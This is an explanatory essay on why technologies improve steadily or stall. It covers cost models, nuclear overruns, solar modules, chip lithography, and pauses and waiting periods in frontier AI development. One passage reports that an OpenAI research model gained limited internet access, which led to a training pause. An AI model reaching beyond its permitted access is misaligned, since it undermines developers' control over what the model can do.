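The last step lets developers drop failures, so a bad idea wastes only one attempt, while a good idea lowers the cost permanently. But each attempt changes d parts together and succeeds only if their combined cost falls, which becomes less likely as d grows.

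If a technology has only one part and each attempt draws a new cost evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of an improvement equals the current cost. Successes therefore become rarer as the cost falls. One attempt in ten succeeds at a cost of 0.1, but only one in a hundred does at 0.01. Each success halves the cost on average. After t attempts, the expected cost is 1/(1 + t).

Linked parts make progress slower. Suppose every part now costs half as much as before. If an attempt changes one part, the next success is half as likely as it was. If it changes three parts, all three new costs have to be low at the same time, so success is only one eighth as likely (½ × ½ × ½). The model also has a parameter γ for how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. The chance that a new version costs less than some low value c is proportional to c^γ. In general, each halving of cost makes the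 next success 2^(γd) times less likely, so the next halving takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. In the long run, cost is therefore proportional to t^(−α), where

α = 1/(γd).

This has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts in place of units produced. The progress ratio, 2^(−α), is the cost after the number of attempts doubles divided by the cost before.

| γd | Progress ratio | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
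|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times |

A ratio of about 80% is common in real cost records. The 23% fall per doubling for solar modules corresponds to a γd of about 2.6 if attempts grow in proportion to production. The long-run rate of improvement depends on how many parts have to change together. The total number of parts doesn't affect that rate, although having more of them delays the start of steady improvement.

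### Why one slow part makes progress erratic

In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. Suppose engineers can reduce the cost of a pump by redesigning the pump itself, which alters six parts, or by redesigning a nearby valve, which alters two. Most improvements to the pump's cost will come from the valve, because an attempt that changes two parts succeeds more often than one that changes six. For each part i, McNerney and colleagues call the smallest number of parts involved in any such attempt d_i^min, which is 2 for the pump. The part with the highest value improves most slowly. As the others get cheaper, it makes up more and more of the total cost, so it sets the long-run rate for the whole technology. The design complexity is therefore

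d* = max(d_i^min),

taken over all the parts, and in general α = 1/(γd*). Each part can improve by its easiest route, as when one success out of ten is enough, but the technology as a whole has to wait for its slowest part.

McNerney and colleagues simulated several seven-part designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four parts shared the highest value of d_i^min, which was 2. Their jumps averaged out, and the total cost fell smoothly. In another, one part had a value of 4 and the next slowest had 2. The slow part soon dominated the cost, which barely changed for long periods and then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that part succeeded. In designs like the second, two runs with the same long-run trend can look very different for most of their history.

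Someone forecasting from the record of such a technology would be surprised both by faster and by slower progress than expected. After a long plateau, a sudden drop in cost speeds progress up relative to the recent trend. A forecast made just after a large drop will probably be too optimistic. Neither surprise means that the underlying rate of improvement has changed.

The model is deliberately crude. It tries changes at random, without the science and past experience that engineers use, and it keeps the design fixed, although real designers often reorganise a product so that fewer parts depend on one another. McNerney and colleagues discuss both limitations. The model also lets the cost of every part fall towards zero, but a real part that needs a certain amount of copper or labour has a minimum cost. As the other parts get cheaper, that part makes up a growing share of the total cost, until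 progress nearly stops.

The most important assumption affecting whether surprises delay a technology or speed it up is that developers can always return to the old design. Costs in the model can therefore never rise, so it can't explain a technology that has become more expensive. Developers may have to accept a worse design if a new safety rule forbids the old one or a supplier stops making one of its components.

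### Do technologies with fewer interactions improve faster?

Engineers can map which parts of a product affect which others in a table called a design structure matrix. McNerney and colleagues proposed using such tables to calculate the design complexity of many technologies and comparing it with how fast each had improved. But making the tables requires long interviews with engineers, and Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, found only one table for a technology with a known rate of improvement.

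Basnet and Magee instead took the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies and counted six words that often appear where an inventor describes one part interfering with another: prevent, undesirable, requirement, fail, disadvantage and overcome. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts per 100,000 words, and CT scanners and superconductors the lowest. The theory predicts that a technology's yearly rate of improvement is proportional to 1/d, so they compared improvement rates, which ranged from 3% to 65% a year, with the inverse of the word count. The correlation was 0.56 (p = 0.002), so the inverse word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates.

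The result supports the theory, but the measure is indirect. Words such as "fail" and "disadvantage" may partly reflect how patent lawyers in each industry write. MRI scanners also had one of the lowest counts, even though they are complex machines. Basnet and Magee had to leave out genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas. They repeated the analysis on 20 random groups of 14 technologies and found correlations between 0.41 and 0.81. One or two unusual technologies are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the groups overlap and all use the same word counts.

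The engineer Daniel Whitney, whom Basnet and Magee cite, offers a physical reason why interactions vary so much. A computer chip processes information using very little power, so its designers can isolate each component from the next. A jet engine has to pass large amounts of power between parts. Engineers must match the parts closely to do this efficiently, and side effects such as heat and vibration are powerful too. Weight limits also force engineers to make a single part do several jobs. If Whitney is right, better management can't remove all of a jet engine's complexity.

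### Size, repetition and customisation

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) sorted energy technologies from "granular" (small, cheap units made in large numbers) to "lumpy" (large, expensive ones). Costs tended to fall faster with each doubling of capacity when units were smaller, and unit size accounted for 33% of the variation in how fast they fell. *Figure 5.15* from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, shows a similar pattern across 41 technologies.

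Repetition seems to be part of the reason small technologies get cheaper faster. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity may be a single reactor, while a gigawatt of solar capacity takes 2.5 million panels of 400 watts each, and each unit is a chance to learn something. But repetition mainly explains why small products go through more doublings, not why their costs should fall further with each one. Wilson and colleagues also measured the fall in cost per doubling of the number of units, with the savings from building larger units removed, and costs still fell further for small technologies. So small units probably have some other advantage as well.

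Simplicity is one candidate. Among technologies that people use directly, such as appliances and vehicles, cheaper ones had far fewer parts, and unit cost accounted for 77% of the variation in the number of parts. This fits the design complexity model only loosely, since that model depends on how many parts change together rather than on the total number. Still, a product with few parts can't have many that affect one another.

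Wilson and colleagues also found that, across 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to increase with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, but to decrease with size for solar and wind farms. This helps to separate the effect of a project's size from the effect of the size of its units. A large solar farm repeats the same work many times, so the crew can learn from mistakes on the first row of panels before installing the second. A larger dam usually needs larger and more complicated versions of the same parts.

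Wilson and colleagues point out that the technologies being compared also differ in many other ways. Cars are fairly small units, but they took a long time to spread because they needed roads and changed how people lived. Some small technologies can't replace large ones, as with an electric bicycle and a plane that crosses oceans. We therefore can't conclude from this pattern that splitting a particular technology into smaller units would make it improve faster.

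Customisation may matter as much as size. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) reviewed published rates of cost reduction and classified technologies by design complexity and by how much developers have to adapt them to each place. According to IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, the analysis covered 12 low-carbon technologies, and highly complex technologies are slow to refine because they are very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory. Customisation is a separate problem because a solution to one building's awkward layout may be useless in the next building, whereas a better process for making a standard LED improves every LED the factory makes afterwards.

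Malhotra and Schmidt therefore warn against applying one country's rate of improvement to the whole world when a technology is complex and needs a lot of adaptation. Builders who learned to work under one set of conditions may have to relearn much of the work elsewhere.

The classification is plausible, but Malhotra and Schmidt developed it for technologies with known track records, and they say researchers still lack a consistent way to measure either property. Sievert and colleagues had experts rate the same two properties, but also tested their method on known histories. A stronger test would classify young technologies now and check their costs in ten years.

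### Five questions to ask about a field

The arithmetic and the evidence suggest five questions. The answers can differ between a component and the product that contains it, as they did for engines and fighters, so the questions are worth asking separately for each.

1. Does the result need every part to work? The number of uncertain parts matters more than the total. If nine of the ten tasks at the start of this section took exactly a year and only the tenth was uncertain, the expected wait for all of them would be 1.37 years instead of 2.93.

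2. Can people drop failures? A battery company can throw away a bad batch and return to last month's recipe. A city with half a tunnel usually has to finish it or lose most of what it has spent. Contracts and regulations can also stop people from going back to something that worked.

3. How much does a trial cost? The useful comparison is with the value of a success. A $10 million prototype is cheap if it could lead to a $1 billion product. The cost includes scarce people as well as money, and it can rise steeply when a small test no longer reveals what developers need to know.

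4. How quickly does feedback arrive? A team that tests one design a week makes 520 attempts in ten years, while one that needs five years to build and test each design makes two. In the design complexity model with γd at 3, and ignoring the slow start, the cost after 520 attempts is about 12% of the cost after one. After two attempts, it is still 79%.

5. Do gains spread? An improvement to a standard product benefits every later unit, and competitors may copy it. When each site needs its own design, or a company keeps its methods secret, other people have to find the same improvement again. Shared designs also spread mistakes, so a hidden fault in a popular component can hold up everyone who uses it.

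## What did surprises do in nuclear power, solar cells and computer chips?

US utilities ordered several standard reactor designs many times, which should have let builders use lessons from one plant to make the next one cheaper. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) checked this using the construction costs of 107 US plants, excluding interest. They looked separately at the four designs with more than 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, because an international guideline assumes that beyond this point costs fall by 6% each time capacity doubles. Costs rose for all four. The first plant was the cheapest of its kind for three designs and among the cheapest for the fourth. Across the whole industry, costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity.

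### Why later reactors cost more

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 categories of cost in 1976 and 1987 for plants with the same type of Westinghouse reactor, though the rest of the design and the conditions on site could still differ. Indirect costs made up 72% of the total increase. These include things like engineering work at head office, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the plant's own materials, equipment and labour.

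The federal database behind these figures lists many reasons for the rise. Safety rules multiplied, engineers kept changing designs to comply with them, and crews had to redo finished work. Morale fell as a result.

The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour also fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials or tools, had too little room to work or got in the way of other crews. Delays like these spread from one task to the next.

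Recent projects did even worse. The owners of VC Summer, a project in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. There and at Vogtle, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than expected under industry guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Factories had made some of the walls as steel modules, which should have saved time, but crews still had to weld the modules together and fit pipes and cables, and the modules needed extra quality checks.

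Regulation explains only part of this. The cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work. Safety also influenced some of the other causes, so its full share is probably higher.

After 1987, the largest cause was a change Westinghouse chose to make. It wanted air to cool the reactor in an emergency without help from operators, so it separated the building's steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to stand on its own, and the steel became five times as thick, which made the shell much more expensive.

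Some utilities built reactors far more cheaply and quickly than others under the same rules. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* compares two cost models of a US reactor entering service in 1987, one for the median plant and one for a small group of the cheapest. The median plant cost $2.529 billion and took 98 months to build, while the cheaper one cost $1.456 billion and took 72 months. In a simulation of the cost difference, including extra interest, rework accounted for 48%, low productivity for 30%, interest for 18% and late supplies for 4%. These shares are rough because the researchers chose many of the simulation's inputs themselves. The 74% gap in construction cost is better evidence because the cost models come from records of real plants.

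### The same physics in China

Chinese reactors rely on the same physics as American and French ones, but they have not become more expensive to build. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been roughly stable since. Chinese builders usually need five or six years to finish a reactor, while French and American builders take roughly twice as long.

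China began by importing reactors, while its own companies did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010 they began making safety-critical components, and the country built about 30 reactors of two domestic types. Some Chinese parts, such as charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. A central authority kept the rules stable and coordinated reactor designs across the country.

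After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, China introduced advanced nuclear safety features sooner, but costs stayed roughly stable. Steady orders probably helped, since suppliers and crews could apply what they had learned at one site to the next.

It is hard to say how much each difference contributed. Cheap state loans can't explain the construction figures, which leave out interest. Low wages could explain why Chinese reactors are cheap, but not why they stayed cheap while wages rose. Liu and colleagues also show that plants with more domestic parts cost less, but those plants tend to be the later ones, which also had more experienced builders.

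France shows that central control is not enough to keep reactor costs down. It built reactors under a national programme, but Liu and colleagues say that it moved away from a proven US design and towards larger, more complex reactors. Their chart understates the cost increase because it puts Flamanville 3, the newest French reactor, at $4 per watt, the low end of the estimates available when they collected the data. In a later clarification, they noted that French government auditors had since put the cost above $10 per watt.

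The Chinese figures are also somewhat uncertain. Liu and colleagues compiled them from public sources, and Eash-Gates and colleagues noted in 2020 that independently verified cost data from China were largely missing. Differences in exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries unreliable, though they matter less for the trend within China. Construction times are easier to check, and they are also shorter in China.

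Even in China, nuclear costs stopped falling about two decades ago. Stable rules and repeated designs seem to have limited the damage from blockers there without bringing steady gains like those in solar power. The cost of making a solar module fell by about 74% between 2001 and 2012 alone.

### How solar modules became cheaper

That figure comes from Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, who set out to explain a fall from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They start from an equation that amounts to

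cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × yield),

where the costs are per module and the yield is the share of production without faults.

Because these quantities multiply, the value of one improvement depends on the others. More efficient cells, for example, save more money when silicon is expensive. To estimate each improvement's saving, Kavlak and colleagues therefore multiply a typical cost for the period (a logarithmic mean) by the logarithm of the change. From 1980 to 2001, the share of sunlight that modules converted into electricity rose from 8% to 13%, and the typical cost was about $12.30 per watt. Higher efficiency saved 12.30 × ln(13/8), or about $6 per watt, out of a total fall of $25.

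| Source of savings | Share of cost reduction, 1980–2001 | Share of cost reduction, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Thinner wafers and less wasted silicon | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |

(A leftover category of factory costs brings each column to 100%.)

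The fall in costs did not depend on any single improvement. Efficiency was the largest source of savings before 2001, and when it contributed less, larger factories contributed more. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that having several sources of savings may explain why costs fell so steadily. In the design complexity model, this means that no slow-improving part came to dominate the total cost.

They also estimate that research and development produced 59% of the savings over the whole period, economies of scale 22%, and learning from routine production 7%. They relied on judgement to assign these shares. For example, they split the savings on non-silicon materials equally between research and scale because they had no data to separate the two.

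Manufacturers planned many of the improvements that lowered costs, so not all of them were surprises. The best candidates for surprises that sped up progress came from outside the solar industry. Solar companies used wafers that chip makers had rejected and adopted wire saws developed elsewhere. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such outside developments contributed at most about 23% of the savings.

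### The silicon shortage

Relying on the chip industry's leftover silicon also made solar companies vulnerable to a serious shortage. In 2004 Germany greatly increased its subsidies for solar power, and demand soon outgrew the supply of polysilicon, the very pure silicon in most solar cells. According to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008), the price rose from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008, and panels stopped getting cheaper.

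Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market* describes a 1999 study for the European Commission that predicted a crisis towards 2005. But in 2002 two industry veterans published a demand forecast that turned out far too low. Silicon producers had too much capacity after the chip slump of 2001 and did not want to expand without firm commitments from solar companies. Those companies saw little reason to pay in advance while silicon was cheap. A new plant takes about three years to build, so supply could not catch up quickly once prices rose.

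High prices then attracted new producers. The number of polysilicon plants grew from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010, even though dozens of other projects failed. According to Bernreuter Research's *The crash of the polysilicon price was merely a matter of time*, the spot price, for immediate delivery, peaked at $475 in April 2008 and fell 88% to $55 by July 2009. New supply may not explain the whole fall, because Germany and Spain were also cutting subsidies. More than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013. Many of the investors who helped end the shortage must have lost money, but solar manufacturers got cheap silicon.

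Manufacturers also learned to use less silicon by making thinner wafers, which didn't end the shortage but made the next one less harmful. Kavlak and colleagues' figures imply that a module took about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2001, counting waste, and about 5 grams in 2012. At the 2001 rate, an extra $225 a kilogram would have added about $3.50 to the $4.08 per watt that a module cost to make. At the 2012 rate, it would have added about $1.20.

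By 2012 silicon cost less than it had in 2001, so a comparison of only those two years would miss the shortage between them. This fits poorly with the random-walk model, which treats shocks as permanent. The shortage reversed itself because it made new plants profitable, and investors then built too many. The cycle has since returned. In PV Tech's *Polysilicon sector could see shortage by 2028 if leaders cut production*, the analyst Johannes Bernreuter expects Chinese prices to stay at around $5 a kilogram through 2027 unless producers cut output more drastically, and warns that a shakeout could lead to another shortage by 2028.

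Installation is the part of solar power most like building a reactor, because crews have to adapt their work to each site. Installation costs had fallen more slowly than panel prices when Farmer and Lafond wrote, but in Baumgärtner and Farmer's longer record they fell about as fast.

Better modules are one reason installation costs could keep up. Between 2001 and 2012, average module efficiency rose from 13% to 15.2%, so each watt needed about 14% less panel area. Even if installers learn nothing new, smaller panel area requires less land, fewer supports and less work on site.

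### The lens that ended a technology

Chip makers print circuits using lithography, in which light shines through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. In the early 2000s, the most advanced machines used a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the industry planned to switch to 157 nanometres in 2007.

The new machines needed lenses made of calcium fluoride, a crystal that other industries had used for years without trouble. The crystal turned out to be birefringent, meaning it bends light by different amounts depending on the light's polarisation. Engineers blamed stress in the crystal and expected a stress-free one to solve the problem, but *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003) reports that birefringence is a property of the crystal itself.

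They could correct for it by combining crystals in two orientations. But each batch of lens material took about three months to make, and the problem delayed development by six to twelve months. The masks and their protective films were not ready either. In May 2003 Intel, one of the technology's original backers, dropped it. Burn Lin's *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel* (2003) cites estimates that toolmakers had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

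The rest of the industry soon had an alternative, because toolmakers found that they could print finer patterns with the existing 193-nanometre light by putting a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. This method, immersion lithography, went from an idea in early 2002 to early production tools scheduled for late 2004 and early 2005, according to *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* (2005). In January 2004 industry leaders chose it over six other contenders. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004) calls the choice conservative, because immersion required much smaller changes to the manufacturing process.

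Immersion surprised people who had expected the industry to need a new wavelength. In the 1990s, experts thought another technology would replace 193-nanometre light by 2006. In the summer of 2003, Intel's head of lithography equipment explained the company's new plan to extend the use of 193-nanometre machines with better lenses and optical tricks, but he did not mention using water.

### The machine that came 15 years late

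Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of a much shorter wavelength, which air and glass absorb, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They produce the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with lasers. A consortium led by Intel began work in 1997 and aimed to have a tool ready for factories in 2004 (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). The Dutch company ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, and the first products with EUV-made chips appeared in 2019. In 2001 toolmakers quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine, but by 2010 a machine cost $120 million.

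As a project, EUV did worse than the average nuclear plant, taking 22 years from 1997 to the first products instead of seven. The last major obstacle was the light source. ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography* reports that the source's power rose from about 25 watts in 2012 to 250 watts in 2017. Without that increase, the machines would have printed too few wafers an hour to be worth their price.

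Chips kept improving during the delay because manufacturers got more out of their older machines. This was slow and expensive. ASML estimates that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation takes 34 lithography steps on the older machines and nine with EUV. VerWey adds that the success of the older machines made EUV less urgent. That success may therefore have lengthened the delay.

Nobody knew which approach would work. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. Canon gave up on X-rays in 2001 and Nikon on electrons in 2005, the year a conference speaker predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." By 2011 Nikon had also left EUV, and ASML was the only company still developing it. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, which all needed the machines, agreed to put in $6 billion.

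### The end of faster clocks

Not every blocked approach in computing had a good substitute. Until the early 2000s, each generation of processors ran at a higher clock speed, which made existing programs faster without any work by programmers. In 2002, according to AnandTech, Intel said it had "positive indications" that its Pentium 4 design could reach about 10 gigahertz. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) reported that the company, whose fastest processor ran at 3.6 gigahertz, had abandoned plans for a 4-gigahertz version.

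The problem was power. A chip's switching power is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is the total capacitance of its circuits, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. In a typical generation, engineers doubled the number of transistors and made each one smaller, so C rose by a factor of about 1.4. Frequency also rose by about 1.4. As long as engineers could cut the voltage by 30%, V² fell by half and the total power barely changed.

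Lower voltages, however, need transistors that switch on more easily, and those leak more current when they are off. According to an article in ACM Queue, this leakage grows exponentially, so voltage cuts have to slow down or stop. If the voltage falls by only 15% per generation while the other trends continue, switching power rises by about 40% each generation and quadruples after four.

Intel and its competitors put several slower processors on one chip instead. This replaced only part of what they had lost, because a program runs faster on several processors only if programmers can divide up its work. Two decades later, ordinary processors still run well below 10 gigahertz.

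### Rising effort behind a steady curve

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, but each doubling took more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the original size would now need at least 36 years for a doubling that used to take two.

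Someone who forecast density by extending the curve would therefore have noticed few blockers, partly because companies kept hiring more people to get around them. If research effort had stopped growing, the curve would probably have flattened even without any unusual technical failure.

### Substitutes and copies

All three industries had serious setbacks, and the damage lasted longest where people had no substitute for what had failed or could not reuse a fix. Chip makers could keep using their old machines while EUV was late, but a utility with a half-built reactor could not switch to another design when the rules changed. A solar manufacturer that finds a way to waste less silicon can use it on every later module, while a fix at one reactor helps the next only if the design, crew and rules are mostly the same.

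That condition makes it harder to classify a technology by its design alone. American and Chinese utilities both repeated reactor designs, with very different results. Someone who knew only that reactors are large and complex would have predicted the American costs better than the Chinese ones. Whether builders can reuse a repair depends on the country and the period as well as the machine.

The explanation only partly fits clock speed. Chip makers had cheap trials, fast feedback and a product they copied by the million, but none of this helped them reach 10 gigahertz, because nobody found a fix to copy. The lack of a full substitute does explain why the loss was permanent, but a forecaster in 2002 would have had trouble seeing that lithography had a full substitute and clock speed didn't.

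EUV raises a similar doubt. By the time it worked, only one company was still trying, with a machine of about 100,000 parts that all had to function together. The arithmetic in the previous section predicts trouble under those conditions, and EUV did arrive very late. If the light source had never got far beyond 25 watts, chip makers might have had to keep using the older machines, and the history of chips would look less like successful substitution.

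Hindsight makes all these substitutes look more obvious than they were. A fairer test would be to ask experts to list the available alternatives before a blocker appears, then check whether fields with longer lists recover faster. The 1997 task force came close to doing this for lithography. It ranked three methods above EUV, and all three lost to EUV, but it was right that the industry had several options.

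## Which parts of AI development resemble large projects, and which resemble chips and solar cells?

A researcher can test an idea for training a small language model in minutes, while a company building a new data centre has to wait for construction, chips and a power supply. AI development includes both kinds of work, so the five questions need separate answers for each part of it. The answers below are rough judgements.

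| Part of AI development | Must every piece work? | Can people drop failures? | Cost of a trial | Time to feedback | Do gains spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm research | Rarely | Yes | Low at small scale | Minutes to weeks | Yes, unless companies keep them secret |
| Chips, power and data centres | Yes, at each site | Rarely, once building starts | High | Years | Equipment yes, site work less |
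| Frontier training and release | Mostly | Yes, but a whole run may be lost | High | Months | Mainly within one company |
| Adoption in organisations | Mostly | Sometimes | Moderate | Months to years | Better models yes, local changes no |

### Algorithm research

Algorithm researchers look for better ways to build and train models. A trial can take little time, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The fastest runs take less than two minutes, and two regular contributors' estimates imply that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work. If an idea fails, the contestants keep the old code. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal settings during training, began in this contest and has since spread widely.

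In pretraining, the first large stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Small tests don't always show how a new pretraining method will work on a developer's largest models, so the developer may find out only after spending millions of dollars on computing.

Companies also keep their results secret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it contained information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy slows the spread of ideas, but companies need it partly because rivals can copy ideas so easily.

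Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, doubts that steady search is enough. He accepts that AI systems may manage a long series of small improvements. But progress may depend on rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units that resemble neurons (connectionism). Choosing experiments and noticing important conceptual problems may also limit research more than writing code does.

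If Ord is right, progress would be much less regular than the number of trials suggests. Suppose the next stage of AI needs one idea that takes ten years to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each year until someone does. The idea has a 10% chance of arriving within 13 months and a 10% chance of taking more than 23 years. Ten times as many researchers would cut both times to a tenth, but only if they searched independently. Researchers who work on the same kind of model may all overlook the same idea.

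The objection is weaker against forecasts that extend a trend. The average rate of progress already reflects the rare ideas of the past, just as a cost trend reflects past strikes and discoveries. AI would fall behind such a forecast only if it now needed ideas that are harder to find than earlier ones.

Since Ord made this argument in July 2026, AI systems have contributed to ideas as well as code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews with OpenAI researchers. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some evidence against Ord's argument, though an insight about pretraining is probably a much smaller step than connectionism was.

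### Chips, power and data centres

A data centre can't run a model until it has a building, chips, cooling and electricity, so it has to wait for whichever arrives last. The most advanced chips depend on ASML's EUV machines, which no other company makes. A problem at ASML would therefore affect nearly every AI developer at once, and competition among developers would not help.

How late the electricity arrives probably depends on where it comes from. In the Boston University data, transmission lines were about a month late on average, while nuclear plants were almost three years late. Like a solar farm, a data centre contains thousands of identical machines, and its owner can often open one hall while crews are still working on the next. But a late grid connection for the whole site delays every hall.

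The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives forecasts from late 2025 for hyperscale data centres (those with a capacity of about 100 megawatts or more). Their worldwide capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. The International Energy Agency projected between 62 and 108.

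The growth rate lets us convert these capacity figures into delays. To get from 36 to 92 gigawatts in six years, capacity has to grow by about 17% a year. At that rate, a world with 86 gigawatts would be about five months behind the experts' forecast, one with 62 gigawatts would be about two and a half years behind, and one with 108 gigawatts would be only about a year ahead. A shortfall might affect AI itself less, because hyperscale data centres also do other work and their owners could give AI a larger share of the capacity.

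A shortage of money could delay many data centres at once. Some LEAP panellists attribute the high value of AI companies and the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble. Others expect better AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to increase companies' revenues dramatically without their hiring more people. If the first group is right, investors could withdraw from dozens of projects in the same year, including projects that had no problems of their own.

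There was no sign of a crash in November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Ord expects the growth of computing power to slow eventually even without a crash, because some of the early growth came from switching existing chip production to AI, and manufacturers can't switch the same factories twice.

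### Frontier training and release

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Each company trains only a few, each training run is expensive, and later stages build on earlier ones. A safety problem at any stage can stop the work.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, Axios reported.

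In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI abandoned the model, but customers waited only about a month longer for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. OpenAI was presumably already working on the successor, so it could drop the model that failed, much as aircraft makers could switch to another engine.

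Anthropic's delay was different because, as Ortutay reported, no particular incident or concern had led to it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if the company has not made enough progress by January.

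The postponed model will arrive at least six weeks later than Anthropic had planned, but AI as a whole may be delayed much less. In a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The main reason is that only the pretraining run stops. Researchers keep looking for better algorithms, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they find in the meantime. But the company loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

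A simplified calculation shows how small that loss can be. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, then working with the old one for 42 extra days puts research behind by

42 × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model makes research 6% faster, s is 1.06 and the loss is 2.4 days. If it doubles the speed of research, the loss is three weeks. The same pause would therefore slow AI down more once AI systems were doing more of the research.

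The calculation leaves out an important case, in which the postponed model would have been the first to have a dangerous capability. That capability would then arrive six weeks later, unless another company developed it first. Lifland also thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. Lifland favours a pause in AI research and so has a reason to find Anthropic's measure inadequate, but that doesn't affect the basic point that a company that stops one activity and continues the others loses less time than the length of the stoppage.

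Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Although 14 days is shorter than six weeks, Lifland predicts that applying the wait to every new model would have a larger effect, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people, by 37 days.

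A repeated wait costs more than its own length because the delays compound. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability of the AI system in use, so that ability A grows as

A′(t) = k × A(t − L),

where L is the waiting period and k is the growth rate without one. Without a wait, A takes a time of 1/k to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With a short wait, it takes about 1/k + L. Every 2.7-fold increase in ability therefore takes about L days longer, and an eightfold increase, which is roughly two of these steps, takes about 2L longer. This is close to the ratio that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, which delayed superintelligence by 126 days. They explain that the effect is not larger because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

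### Adoption in organisations

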